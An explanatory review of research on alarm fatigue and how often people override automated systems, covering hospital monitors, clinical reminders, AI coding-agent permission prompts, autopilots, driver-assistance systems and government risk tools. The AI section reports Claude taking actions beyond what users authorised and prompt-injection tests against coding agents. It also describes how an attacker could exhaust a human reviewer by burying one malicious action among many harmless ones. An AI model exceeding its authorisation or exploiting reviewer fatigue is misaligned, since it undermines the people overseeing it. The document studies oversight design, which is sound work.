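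Misses mainly reduced reliance (trusting the alarm when it is silent), but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance (responding when it sounds). Students whose alarm gave false alarms steered worse than those with the perfect alarm even while their alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge even though this alarm never missed a failure. They were also worse than the group without an alarm at telling failures from normal readings, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0 against 3.0. The group whose alarm missed failures scored 2.6, which was not significantly different from the score of the group without an alarm.

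Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when alarms could make both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". The experimenters compared each student's threshold for reporting a threat with and without cues. When 75% of the red cues were right, students did not rely on the green cues at all, although 90% of those were right. When 95% of the red cues were right, students did rely on the green ones. The accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones.

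An override rate for alarms therefore misses part of the damage false alarms do. It includes the alarms people dismiss, but not the work they neglect because they no longer trust the system when it is silent.

### Bedside monitors

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every patient monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Monitors for 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms that month. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurses with doctorates checked 12,671 alarms warning of serious heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false.

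That percentage depends heavily on one patient, who produced 45% of the checked alarms because the monitor could not properly read weak signals from the patient's heart. Another patient, who had a persistent irregular heartbeat, set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Staff could have turned one of this patient's alarms into a silent message and raised the limit for another, but left the settings unchanged.

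An alarm can also be correct and still need no response. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about patients' conditions were correct, but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 39% were correct and 1% were actionable. Nurses on that ward needed a doctor's order to change the limits that set off an alarm, and this extra step may have exposed them to more unnecessary alarms.

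Bonafide and colleagues then timed how long nurses outside the room took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Recent nonactionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
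|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

Nurses generally responded more slowly after more nonactionable alarms, although the median on the ward did not follow this pattern. Fatigue could explain the delays, but the study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. Nurses may also have reasonably chosen to finish what they were doing first if they had already walked to the room several times for nothing. Most alarms sent the room number to the nurse's phone but no clinical details, so she often had to go to the room to find out what was wrong. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes later research by Bonafide and his colleagues, who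 found that response times also varied with how long nurses had been working, the severity of the child's condition and the number of patients per nurse.

Staff can stay alert to serious alarms while neglecting minor ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, such as those for a loose sensor. Staff typically confirmed the most severe clinical alarms in 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the typical response to a severe alarm and about 21 seconds for a less severe one. But staff can confirm an alarm without assessing the patient, so these times only measure how quickly they dealt with the monitor.

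### Is it the number of alerts or the repetition?

"Alert fatigue" can mean at least two things: clinicians have too much information to sort through (overload), or they stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often (habituation). A hospital would deal with overload by removing unhelpful alerts and might deal with habituation by changing how an old alert looks.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for evidence of both in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about one reminder in five but fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so drug-alert acceptance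 had little room to fall further.

Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a rate of 20% would fall to 14%. If the extra reminder caused this drop, going from three reminders to four would reduce the average number a clinician acted on from 0.60 per visit to 0.56.

About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Workload, measured by patients and visits per year, made no detectable difference.

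These figures compare different clinicians, so they do not establish that extra reminders lower acceptance. A reminder usually stops after a vaccination but is likely to come back if the clinician ignores it. Clinicians who accept fewer reminders may therefore receive more of them, and more repeats, even if they are no more tired than their colleagues.

Counting repeats also exaggerates how often people decide to override. If a patient refuses a flu vaccine in October, returns four times that winter, and the doctor dismisses the reminder at all five visits, the log records five overrides for one refusal. Chrome's repeated certificate warnings distorted its click-through rate in the same way. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time and 52% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

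Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no clear evidence that clinicians got used to a particular reminder over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and later in the season more patients would already have been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians had already seen thousands of others, so any habit of dismissing them may have formed before the study began. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

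The number of alerts seems to matter, but probably less than the phrase "alert fatigue" suggests. When the Boston hospital halved its interrupting drug-interaction alerts, acceptance rose by only a few percentage points. People can also dismiss alerts quickly because they are badly timed, even without any fatigue. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied also appeared when a chart was opened.

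### Approving an AI agent's commands

Users of an AI coding agent that asks permission before each command are in a similar position, except that the easiest response is to agree. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

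Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve, but it suspects that many users approve them by reflex. Its evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work.

This comparison does suggest that Claude Code's users are willing to say no. But plans and commands differ in several ways besides how often they appear:

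- A plan gives people more to disagree with. A programmer might dislike its scope, its order or its choice of database, while a command to run the tests leaves little to object to.
- Rejecting a plan costs less, because the agent hasn't started the work. Rejecting a command halfway through a task interrupts it.
- Someone who rejects a plan may only want a small change, so some of the 39% may be closer to modifications than to refusals.
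- Once the user has corrected the plan, the commands that carry it out should contain fewer surprises.

The 36-percentage-point gap between the two rejection rates could therefore come from fatigue, friction or a real difference in how often users disagree.

### The tester study

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command (a seeded error). The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

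Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

An approval is therefore poor evidence that someone reviewed the command. More than six in seven testers approved a command they should have stopped, and their session logs would look the same if they had examined it and found it safe.

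The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue building up during a session can't explain why about 83% missed the command near the start. The testers may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have seen no reason to worry about damage to a test environment. Some of the fall may also reflect differences between testers rather than changes within them. Unless the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster and reading less.

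The catch rate also doesn't show whether testers became less attentive or just less willing to reject commands. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often they rejected harmless commands. Suppose they rejected 3% of these early in a session. If they still rejected 3% late in the session, their sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they rejected only 0.5% by then, their sensitivity would still be about 0.9, and they would only have required stronger evidence before rejecting a command. They might have done so because they were in a hurry to finish, or because they had learned from 50 harmless prompts that dangerous ones were rare.

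Rejecting a command was equally difficult for every group of testers, so the experiment does not measure the effect of friction. The testers were also not risking their own code. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful and would know better which files matter, but they might also have become used to the prompts over months rather than a single session.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the classifier. It compared the classifier with people answering the existing prompts, but not with people answering fewer or clearer ones. Even so, the difference on these commands is very large. The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

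The classifier did somewhat worse on actions from real work. In the earlier article, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised. Some of these actions were in the sample because an employee had rejected them, so careful reviewers do catch some unauthorised actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

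Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model labeled 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. This supports the tester study, but it cannot show how much harm the approval prompts themselves failed to prevent, because users were not randomly assigned to manual approval or the classifier and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

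### Turning the prompts off

Many users avoid repeated prompts by giving permission in advance. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run some shell commands (text commands to the operating system) without asking. Some of these rules allowed every shell command. Many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which gives Claude Code almost as much freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

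Rules that approve commands automatically make accepting almost effortless, but they also change the measured override rate. Suppose an agent wants to run 1,000 commands and the user would reject 30 of them, or 3%. She writes a rule that approves 800 of the commands, including 10 she would have rejected. She now rejects 20 of the remaining 200, so her override rate rises to 10% even though she stops fewer commands. A manager who saw only the rate might think she had become more vigilant.

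On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, unless users had already chosen another setting. An update on 22 October announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans, but gave no newer figures on how people answer prompts. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. People see fewer prompts with the classifier, and a larger share of them should deserve attention, so approval rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

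Overriding the classifier can be harder than approving a prompt. The classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take such an action, the user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand, so the rule works rather like a near-hard stop in a hospital.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned a test that used hidden instructions to try to trick both companies' agents into harmful actions. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with the classifier, while 5.8% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Auto-review mode and 19% against the same model with full access. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. The test measured how well automated checks resist attacks, not how carefully Codex users review prompts.

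### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

If each prompt uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about every action could let more dangerous ones through than asking about only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. An automated guard scores each of an agent's proposed actions for risk, lets low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

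r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the probability of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% after 45 reviews and a minimum of 20% after 65.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, many chosen because they were hard to judge, and varied how many actions the guard sent to the reviewer.

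| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that sends too few actions to the reviewer lets dangerous ones run unseen, but one that sends too many tires the reviewer with harmless requests before the dangerous ones arrive. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the guard sends on 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends on only 26%, the reviewer starts to tire after about 100 harmless actions.

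These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers. In the simulation, reviewers also never recover during breaks, and rejecting is as easy as approving. Ancker and colleagues found that the number of reminders per visit and the share of repeats predicted whether clinicians accepted reminders, but the amount of work did not, which gives some reason to doubt that the number of reviews is the right measure of load.

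The model also seems to overestimate reviewers. Its exhausted reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than the roughly 17% that Anthropic's testers caught when they were fresh. If real reviewers performed like those testers, the choice of how many prompts to show might matter less than the model suggests. Suppose a guard sent the reviewer only 25 of 100 actions, and those 25 included 60% of the dangerous ones. A fresh reviewer who caught 17% of those would stop about 10% of all the dangerous actions. If the guard instead sent all 100 actions, and the reviewer caught 17% of the dangerous ones in the first half and 5% in the second, the reviewer would stop about 11%.

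## What keeps people from taking control back from a running system?

To override a running system, a person has to interrupt it, do part of its job by hand and usually restart it. The time and physical effort these steps take discourage people more than the number of clicks does.

For example, a supermarket cleaner supervises a robot that scrubs the floor. The robot turns into an aisle it has already scrubbed, which will waste 20 seconds. She would need 25 seconds to walk over, stop it, push it to the next aisle and restart its program. She sees the mistake but lets the robot carry on, because stepping in would take five seconds more than it would save. If this happens 30 times a week, the robot wastes ten minutes and the log shows no overrides.

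Taking over is worthwhile only if

B > S + R

B is the loss that the takeover prevents, S is the time it takes to take control and do the work by hand, and R is the time it takes to hand control back. If a new restart button cut S + R from 25 seconds to 15, the cleaner would gain five seconds each time she stepped in. She might then correct every one of these mistakes, even though the robot was no worse than before. As with the café tips, friction mostly hides small disagreements, and she would still stop the robot immediately if it were heading for a child.

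### An autopilot that nobody used as intended

Kirlik's *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1991; journal version 1993) applied similar reasoning to the decision to switch automation on. In the experiment behind it, five people each flew a simulated helicopter while typing commands for four other craft. They could fly by hand or use an autopilot, which was slower and burned more fuel. The experimenters expected them to turn on the autopilot whenever they had to type and then return to flying by hand.

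None of the five people switched to the autopilot specifically to type commands. Two used it almost all the time and one almost never. The other two switched back and forth, but were no more likely to use it while typing. Engaging the autopilot took 5–10 seconds because they had to mark a destination on a map, while typing a command took only 5–15 seconds. Some commands were also urgent, and they could lose a helicopter if they delayed.

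To work out what a well-practised person should do, Kirlik used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices in a changing situation. The autopilot earns one point per second, flying by hand earns M points, and a stationary helicopter earns nothing. The person types for an average of 10 seconds after every 40 seconds of not typing. If late commands carry no penalty, the average points per second are roughly:

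Always fly by hand: 40M / 50

Use the autopilot only while typing: (40M + 10) / (50 + E + D)

Suppose flying by hand is 40% better than the autopilot, and disengaging the autopilot takes about one second. Always flying by hand then earns 1.12 points per second. Switching between the two earns 1.27 if the autopilot takes one second to engage, but only 1.12 if it takes eight, which is about how long Kirlik's participants needed. They would have gained nothing by using the autopilot as its designers intended. When Kirlik added a heavy penalty for late commands, switching was better than always flying by hand only if engaging the autopilot took a second or less.

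Kirlik built the model after seeing how people behaved, and could not measure precisely how much they lost when a command was late. The model therefore shows that ignoring the autopilot could have been sensible, but not that this was why people ignored it. Kirlik also cites an earlier flight simulation in which people were reluctant to use an autopilot because engaging it took too much time and effort.

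The same reasoning can explain why people leave automation on. Kirlik's participants could turn the autopilot off in one second, but turning it back on took about eight. Someone who wanted to correct its course for three seconds would have needed about nine more to switch, so even a brief takeover was slow despite the quick off switch. When switching is slow, people may do better to stay in one mode, and an observer will then count few takeovers whichever mode they choose.

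### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define the use of automation as people voluntarily turning it on or off. They call relying on it too much misuse and using it too little disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

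Kirlik's model shows that leaving a useful aid switched off can be the best choice, even though it looks like disuse. Similarly, the supermarket cleaner who lets a robot make mistakes doesn't trust it too much. Training her to be more sceptical wouldn't change her behaviour, but making the robot faster to restart would. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) predict that people's use of an aid depends on how reliable it is compared with doing the task by hand. That comparison matters, but it leaves out the time and effort needed to switch between the two.

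The crew of the Royal Majesty probably did not realise that anything was wrong before the ship ran aground. The difficulty of taking control is a poor explanation for their failure to correct the course, because doing so would have been a very small burden compared with running aground.

Pilots may also try to take control and fail, and a count of completed takeovers would miss these attempts. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. The copilot accidentally engaged a mode for climbing away while the crew was trying to land. With the design at the time, pilots could not override the autopilot by pushing against it with the controls, and the crew did not work out what was resisting them. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

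The easiest possible override is not always the best, because a pilot might disconnect a system by accident. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, substantial numbers said that overriding their automation was too easy, too difficult or both.

### Systems that need consent and systems that need a veto

A designer can make a system wait for a person's approval before it acts, which researchers call management by consent. Under management by exception, the system acts unless someone vetoes the action, often within a time limit. When the person is too busy to respond, the action is therefore blocked under the first design and goes ahead under the second.

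Suppose an automated system proposes 100 actions, 10 of them wrong, and its operator has time to check 40. Those 40 include four of the wrong actions, and she rejects all four. If each action needs her approval, the 36 good actions she checked go ahead and the 60 she did not check never happen. If actions go ahead unless she vetoes them, 96 go ahead, including six wrong ones. She rejects four actions under either design, so the number of rejections does not reflect this difference in outcomes. If she approves the last 60 without reading them to clear the queue, the approval design lets through the same six wrong actions.

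The pilots in the survey strongly preferred systems that needed their consent to act, mainly because these kept them in control. They became more favourable to veto systems, which act unless stopped, when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. People may therefore prefer veto systems when they are busy and least able to check them.

Requiring consent does not ensure that people notice errors. For *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots respond to air traffic control instructions while flying eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict. In some descents, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately.

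The pilots often missed the conflict and so failed to stop the proposed action, especially under time pressure. They were worst at noticing when the automation carried out an instruction wrongly, particularly if it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. An easier reject button would not have helped pilots who missed the conflict. The experiment tested only automation that needed the pilot's consent to act, so it cannot show whether pilots would have done better or worse with a veto.

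Two experiments by Ruff and colleagues compared consent and veto systems, with people supervising up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that performance was better with the consent system in the first experiment, but that the second found no difference.

Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own experiment, in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. They randomly assigned three people to each of four versions of the software. In three versions, the operator gave the orders to arm and fire. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator used a veto box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Everyone completed a quiet session with seven unexpected events and a busy one with 13. Sometimes a chat message announced that a target was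 no longer on the list, and the operator had to stop the attack on it.

Operators destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones. People with the veto version made more of these errors than people with two of the other versions, although they answered questions about the current situation somewhat better. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, but people with the most basic version, who had to order every shot themselves, also made more errors. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, and with three people per version, the experiment could detect only very large differences.

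Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* that the veto version performed best on several other measures. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto design may suit reconnaissance but may be unacceptable for releasing weapons, where a single missed veto can be catastrophic.

### How often drivers switch off assistance

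Drivers can briefly override a car's assistance system, for instance by steering against it, or switch it off. Switching it off takes effort once but prevents all later interventions, so it can be worthwhile even if no single intervention is worth overriding.

The best recent evidence on how difficulty affects this choice comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation that insurers fund. For *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (2024), Cox, Reagan and Cicchino had observers check the settings of 2,384 cars that owners brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. They looked at lane departure systems, which warn drivers who drift out of their lane or steer the car back. All these systems kept their setting from one trip to the next.

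The lane system was on in 93.4% of cars that required a settings menu to turn it off, and in 80.7% of cars with a button for this. It was therefore off about three times as often in cars with a button (19.3% against 6.6%). After adjusting for manufacturer, the car's age, mileage and several other factors, Cox and colleagues estimated that systems with a menu were 15% more likely to be on. Manufacturers decided which cars got a menu, so other differences between the designs could explain part of the gap.

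Some Mazdas had only a button for turning the system off, and others had a menu. Only 1% of drivers with just the button turned the system off, compared with 0% of those with a menu. Making a system harder to turn off has little effect if people already want it on. However, the Mazdas with a menu also had a button that disabled the system until the next trip, and the observers did not record how often drivers used it.

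An earlier IIHS study of 184 Hondas found lane warnings on in only a third of the cars, but collision warnings on in all but one, according to The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017). Drivers could turn off the lane warning with a button, while turning off the collision warning took several menu steps in two of the three models, according to ITS International. The third model, the CR-V, had a button for its collision system, yet all six CR-Vs in the study had the system on. Six cars are very few, but they suggest that drivers also disliked the lane warnings more.

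Lane warnings can go off often in ordinary driving, for example when someone changes lanes without signalling. Cox and colleagues found that Hyundai and Kia, the two manufacturers that relied mainly on sounds, had the lowest shares of lane systems switched on. They also found that 70% of cars with speed warnings had the visual warning on, but only 14% of those that could also sound an alert had the sound on. Some cars left the factory with these warnings off, so their drivers may never have chosen to turn them off.

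Between 2016 and 2023, the share of cars in IIHS studies with lane systems on rose from 51% to 87%. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox says the newer designs are "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". The later sample also contained many more Mazdas and Volvos, whose drivers usually leave the systems on, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from the systems being harder to turn off.

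Surveys suggest that many drivers turn assistance off at least occasionally. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports that 54% of 1,561 UK car owners surveyed in January 2025 sometimes turned off at least one of five features. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59% of more than 500 lorry drivers said they did not use their assistance systems continuously. trans.info gives more of the German figures.

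| Feature | UK car owners who sometimes turn it off | German lorry drivers who turn it off or don't use it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 42% | 56% |
| Speed assistance | 46% | 16% |
| Emergency braking | 34% | 5% |

These figures are not comparable with the IIHS rates, because an observer at a dealership sees the setting at one moment, while a survey also counts someone who turned the feature off on one narrow road last year. Drivers' reasons differ by feature. Half of the UK owners who turned off lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting, whereas most who turned off speed assistance felt they didn't need it.

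### European rules on switching safety systems off

EU law deliberately makes some vehicle safety systems harder to switch off. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires lorries and buses to have emergency braking, lane departure warnings and detection of nearby pedestrians and cyclists. Drivers can switch these systems off only one at a time, through a sequence of actions, and the systems must come back on whenever the vehicle restarts. Intelligent speed assistance, which tells drivers when they exceed the limit, must also have an off switch and return to normal operation at each restart.

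The automatic reset may add more friction than the sequence of actions needed to switch the system off. If switching it off takes five seconds, a driver who makes 1,000 trips a year needs only five seconds if the setting is saved, but about 83 minutes if it resets every trip. The reset also affects the count of deactivations, since one driver with one settled preference could produce 1,000 of them a year, much as one person can repeatedly override the same browser warning.

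Regulators can also give drivers fewer reasons to switch a system off. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) requires emergency lane-keeping systems to warn the driver when the vehicle crosses a dashed line, but does not require them to steer it back into its lane. The European Commission's stated reason is that unnecessary interventions may prompt drivers to switch the system off and lose its protection.

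When the drivers most dissatisfied with a system switch it off, the measured override rate can fall because their overrides are no longer counted. Suppose a lane-keeping system corrects each of 100 drivers 100 times a year. Eighty drivers steer against five corrections each, and the other 20 steer against 50 each, for an override rate of 14%. If those 20 switch the system off, the rate falls to 5%.

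### What a count of takeovers includes

A count of how often drivers take over from a car that is steering itself combines several kinds of event.

| Reason for taking over | Example | What it suggests about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | The car is moving into the wrong lane | The driver thinks it has made a mistake |
| Caution | The driver brakes near a school in case a child runs out | It may have been about to act correctly |
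| Discomfort | The car follows a lorry more closely than the driver likes | It may be safe but unpleasant |
| System request | The car can no longer detect the lane markings and alerts the driver | It has reached a limit and handed over |

A driver who takes over because the car requested it is following the system's advice, so this is not an override. When a driver brakes out of caution, it is difficult to say whether the override was appropriate, because nobody can observe what the car would have done otherwise.

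Suppose a test driver takes over 20 times in 1,000 miles: three times out of disagreement with the car, five out of caution, four out of discomfort and eight at the car's request. An update then lets the car handle light rain, and its requests fall from eight to two. The total falls to 14, a 30% improvement, although the driver disagrees with the car as often as before. Next, the developer makes the system easier to restart, so the driver takes over out of caution 11 times instead of five, and the total returns to 20. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the second change had undone the benefits of the first.

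Cars also differ in which actions end automated steering. According to The Verge Today (2024), General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop keeping the car centred in its lane when the driver steers. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane. A driver who edges away from passing lorries ten times could register ten takeovers in a Tesla and none in a Ford. If the Tesla driver gets tired of switching lane centring back on and stops edging away, the Tesla count also falls to zero, even though the driver still wants more room.

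## What happens when an override needs a written reason or a supervisor's approval?

Overriding a system from a desk takes little physical effort, but an official may have to explain the decision or get permission for it. The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next action for staff to consider in an immigration case. Under the tool's 2023 manual, staff who reject a recommendation have to choose a reason and explain it, while those who accept one only have to confirm their choice.

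Requiring a written reason takes more staff time when the recommendations are worse. Suppose a caseworker reviews 60 recommendations a day, and that confirming one takes a few seconds but explaining a rejection takes two minutes. If she disagrees with three, she spends six minutes on explanations. If someone adds a badly written rule to the software and she disagrees with 18, she spends 36 minutes, so the pressure to accept recommendations grows as more of them are wrong.

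Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes the campaign group's complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. It calls the one-sided demand for reasons a "design nudge" that discourages proper scrutiny. It also identifies a second nudge: caseworkers have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. The effect of this time difference is harder to predict. Caseworkers who have second thoughts about an acceptance may find it too late to change, but those who know the rule might reject when in doubt because a rejection is easier to undo.

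Before the complaint, the Home Office said in correspondence that appears in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that IPIC only suggests which cases to work on, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International argues that the recommendations feed into decisions about detention, removal and access to services.

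The absence of targets removes one possible pressure to accept, but staff still have to fill in the form. The Home Office also said that accepting a recommendation does not make the action happen, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. If the same caseworker has to do this straight away and it takes three minutes, accepting takes longer than rejecting. Without timings for both routes, nobody outside the Home Office can tell which takes more effort, or by how much.

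Acceptance figures would help, but the Home Office does not appear to have published any. In a 2023 reply to an information request, which the ICO quotes, it described yearly checks on random samples of data from the tool's features and rules. Those checks would not reveal whether staff had stopped questioning the recommendations. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* covers a related tool that recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It gives a Home Office figure of more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day, but this figure does not show how the reviews ended. According to Privacy International, reviewers can only accept or reject this tool's recommendation. A separate automated "harm score" sets the minimum time a person stays on the tag.

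Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating the complaint. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* listed no outcome at the end of May 2026. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still included IPIC among the tools the Home Office was testing or using.

An override rate is missing for IPIC but available for Poland's employment offices. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, reports that advisers there moved job seekers out of the category the program had chosen in fewer than 1% of cases. Given the working conditions in those offices, this rate is a poor guide to how often the advisers thought the program was right.

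### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score in child protection since August 2016. When someone phones to report suspected abuse or neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool rates the family from 1 to 20, mainly using the county's own records. A call screener then decides whether the county should investigate. At the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

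For a time, the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high for some families and too low for others. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

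This is good evidence that an approval requirement does not stop people from noticing errors or acting on them. The screeners had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so if the software had overlooked an earlier case against a parent, for example, a screener might have found it in the file. Errors of this kind are easier to catch than a correct calculation that predicts the wrong outcome for a particular child. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged the displayed scores against the corrected ones, which are still only estimates of risk.

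The study does not show how many overrides the approval rule prevented. Families with the highest scores differ from other families, and the county had no comparison group of screeners who could override those scores without approval. Screeners might have overridden more of the wrong scores if the rule had not existed, but they might also have closed cases that a supervisor would have been right to keep open.

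Other research on the county suggests that the overrides did some good by reducing a racial disparity. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was nine percentage points with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The smaller gap does not prove that the screeners' decisions were more accurate, and how they compared with the algorithm's on accuracy depended on the measure used.

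Screeners also faced pressures other than the approval rule. In interviews and observations for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how much screeners relied on the score. A screener who could override a middling score without a supervisor's approval might still have hesitated if she thought managers were watching how often she disagreed with it.

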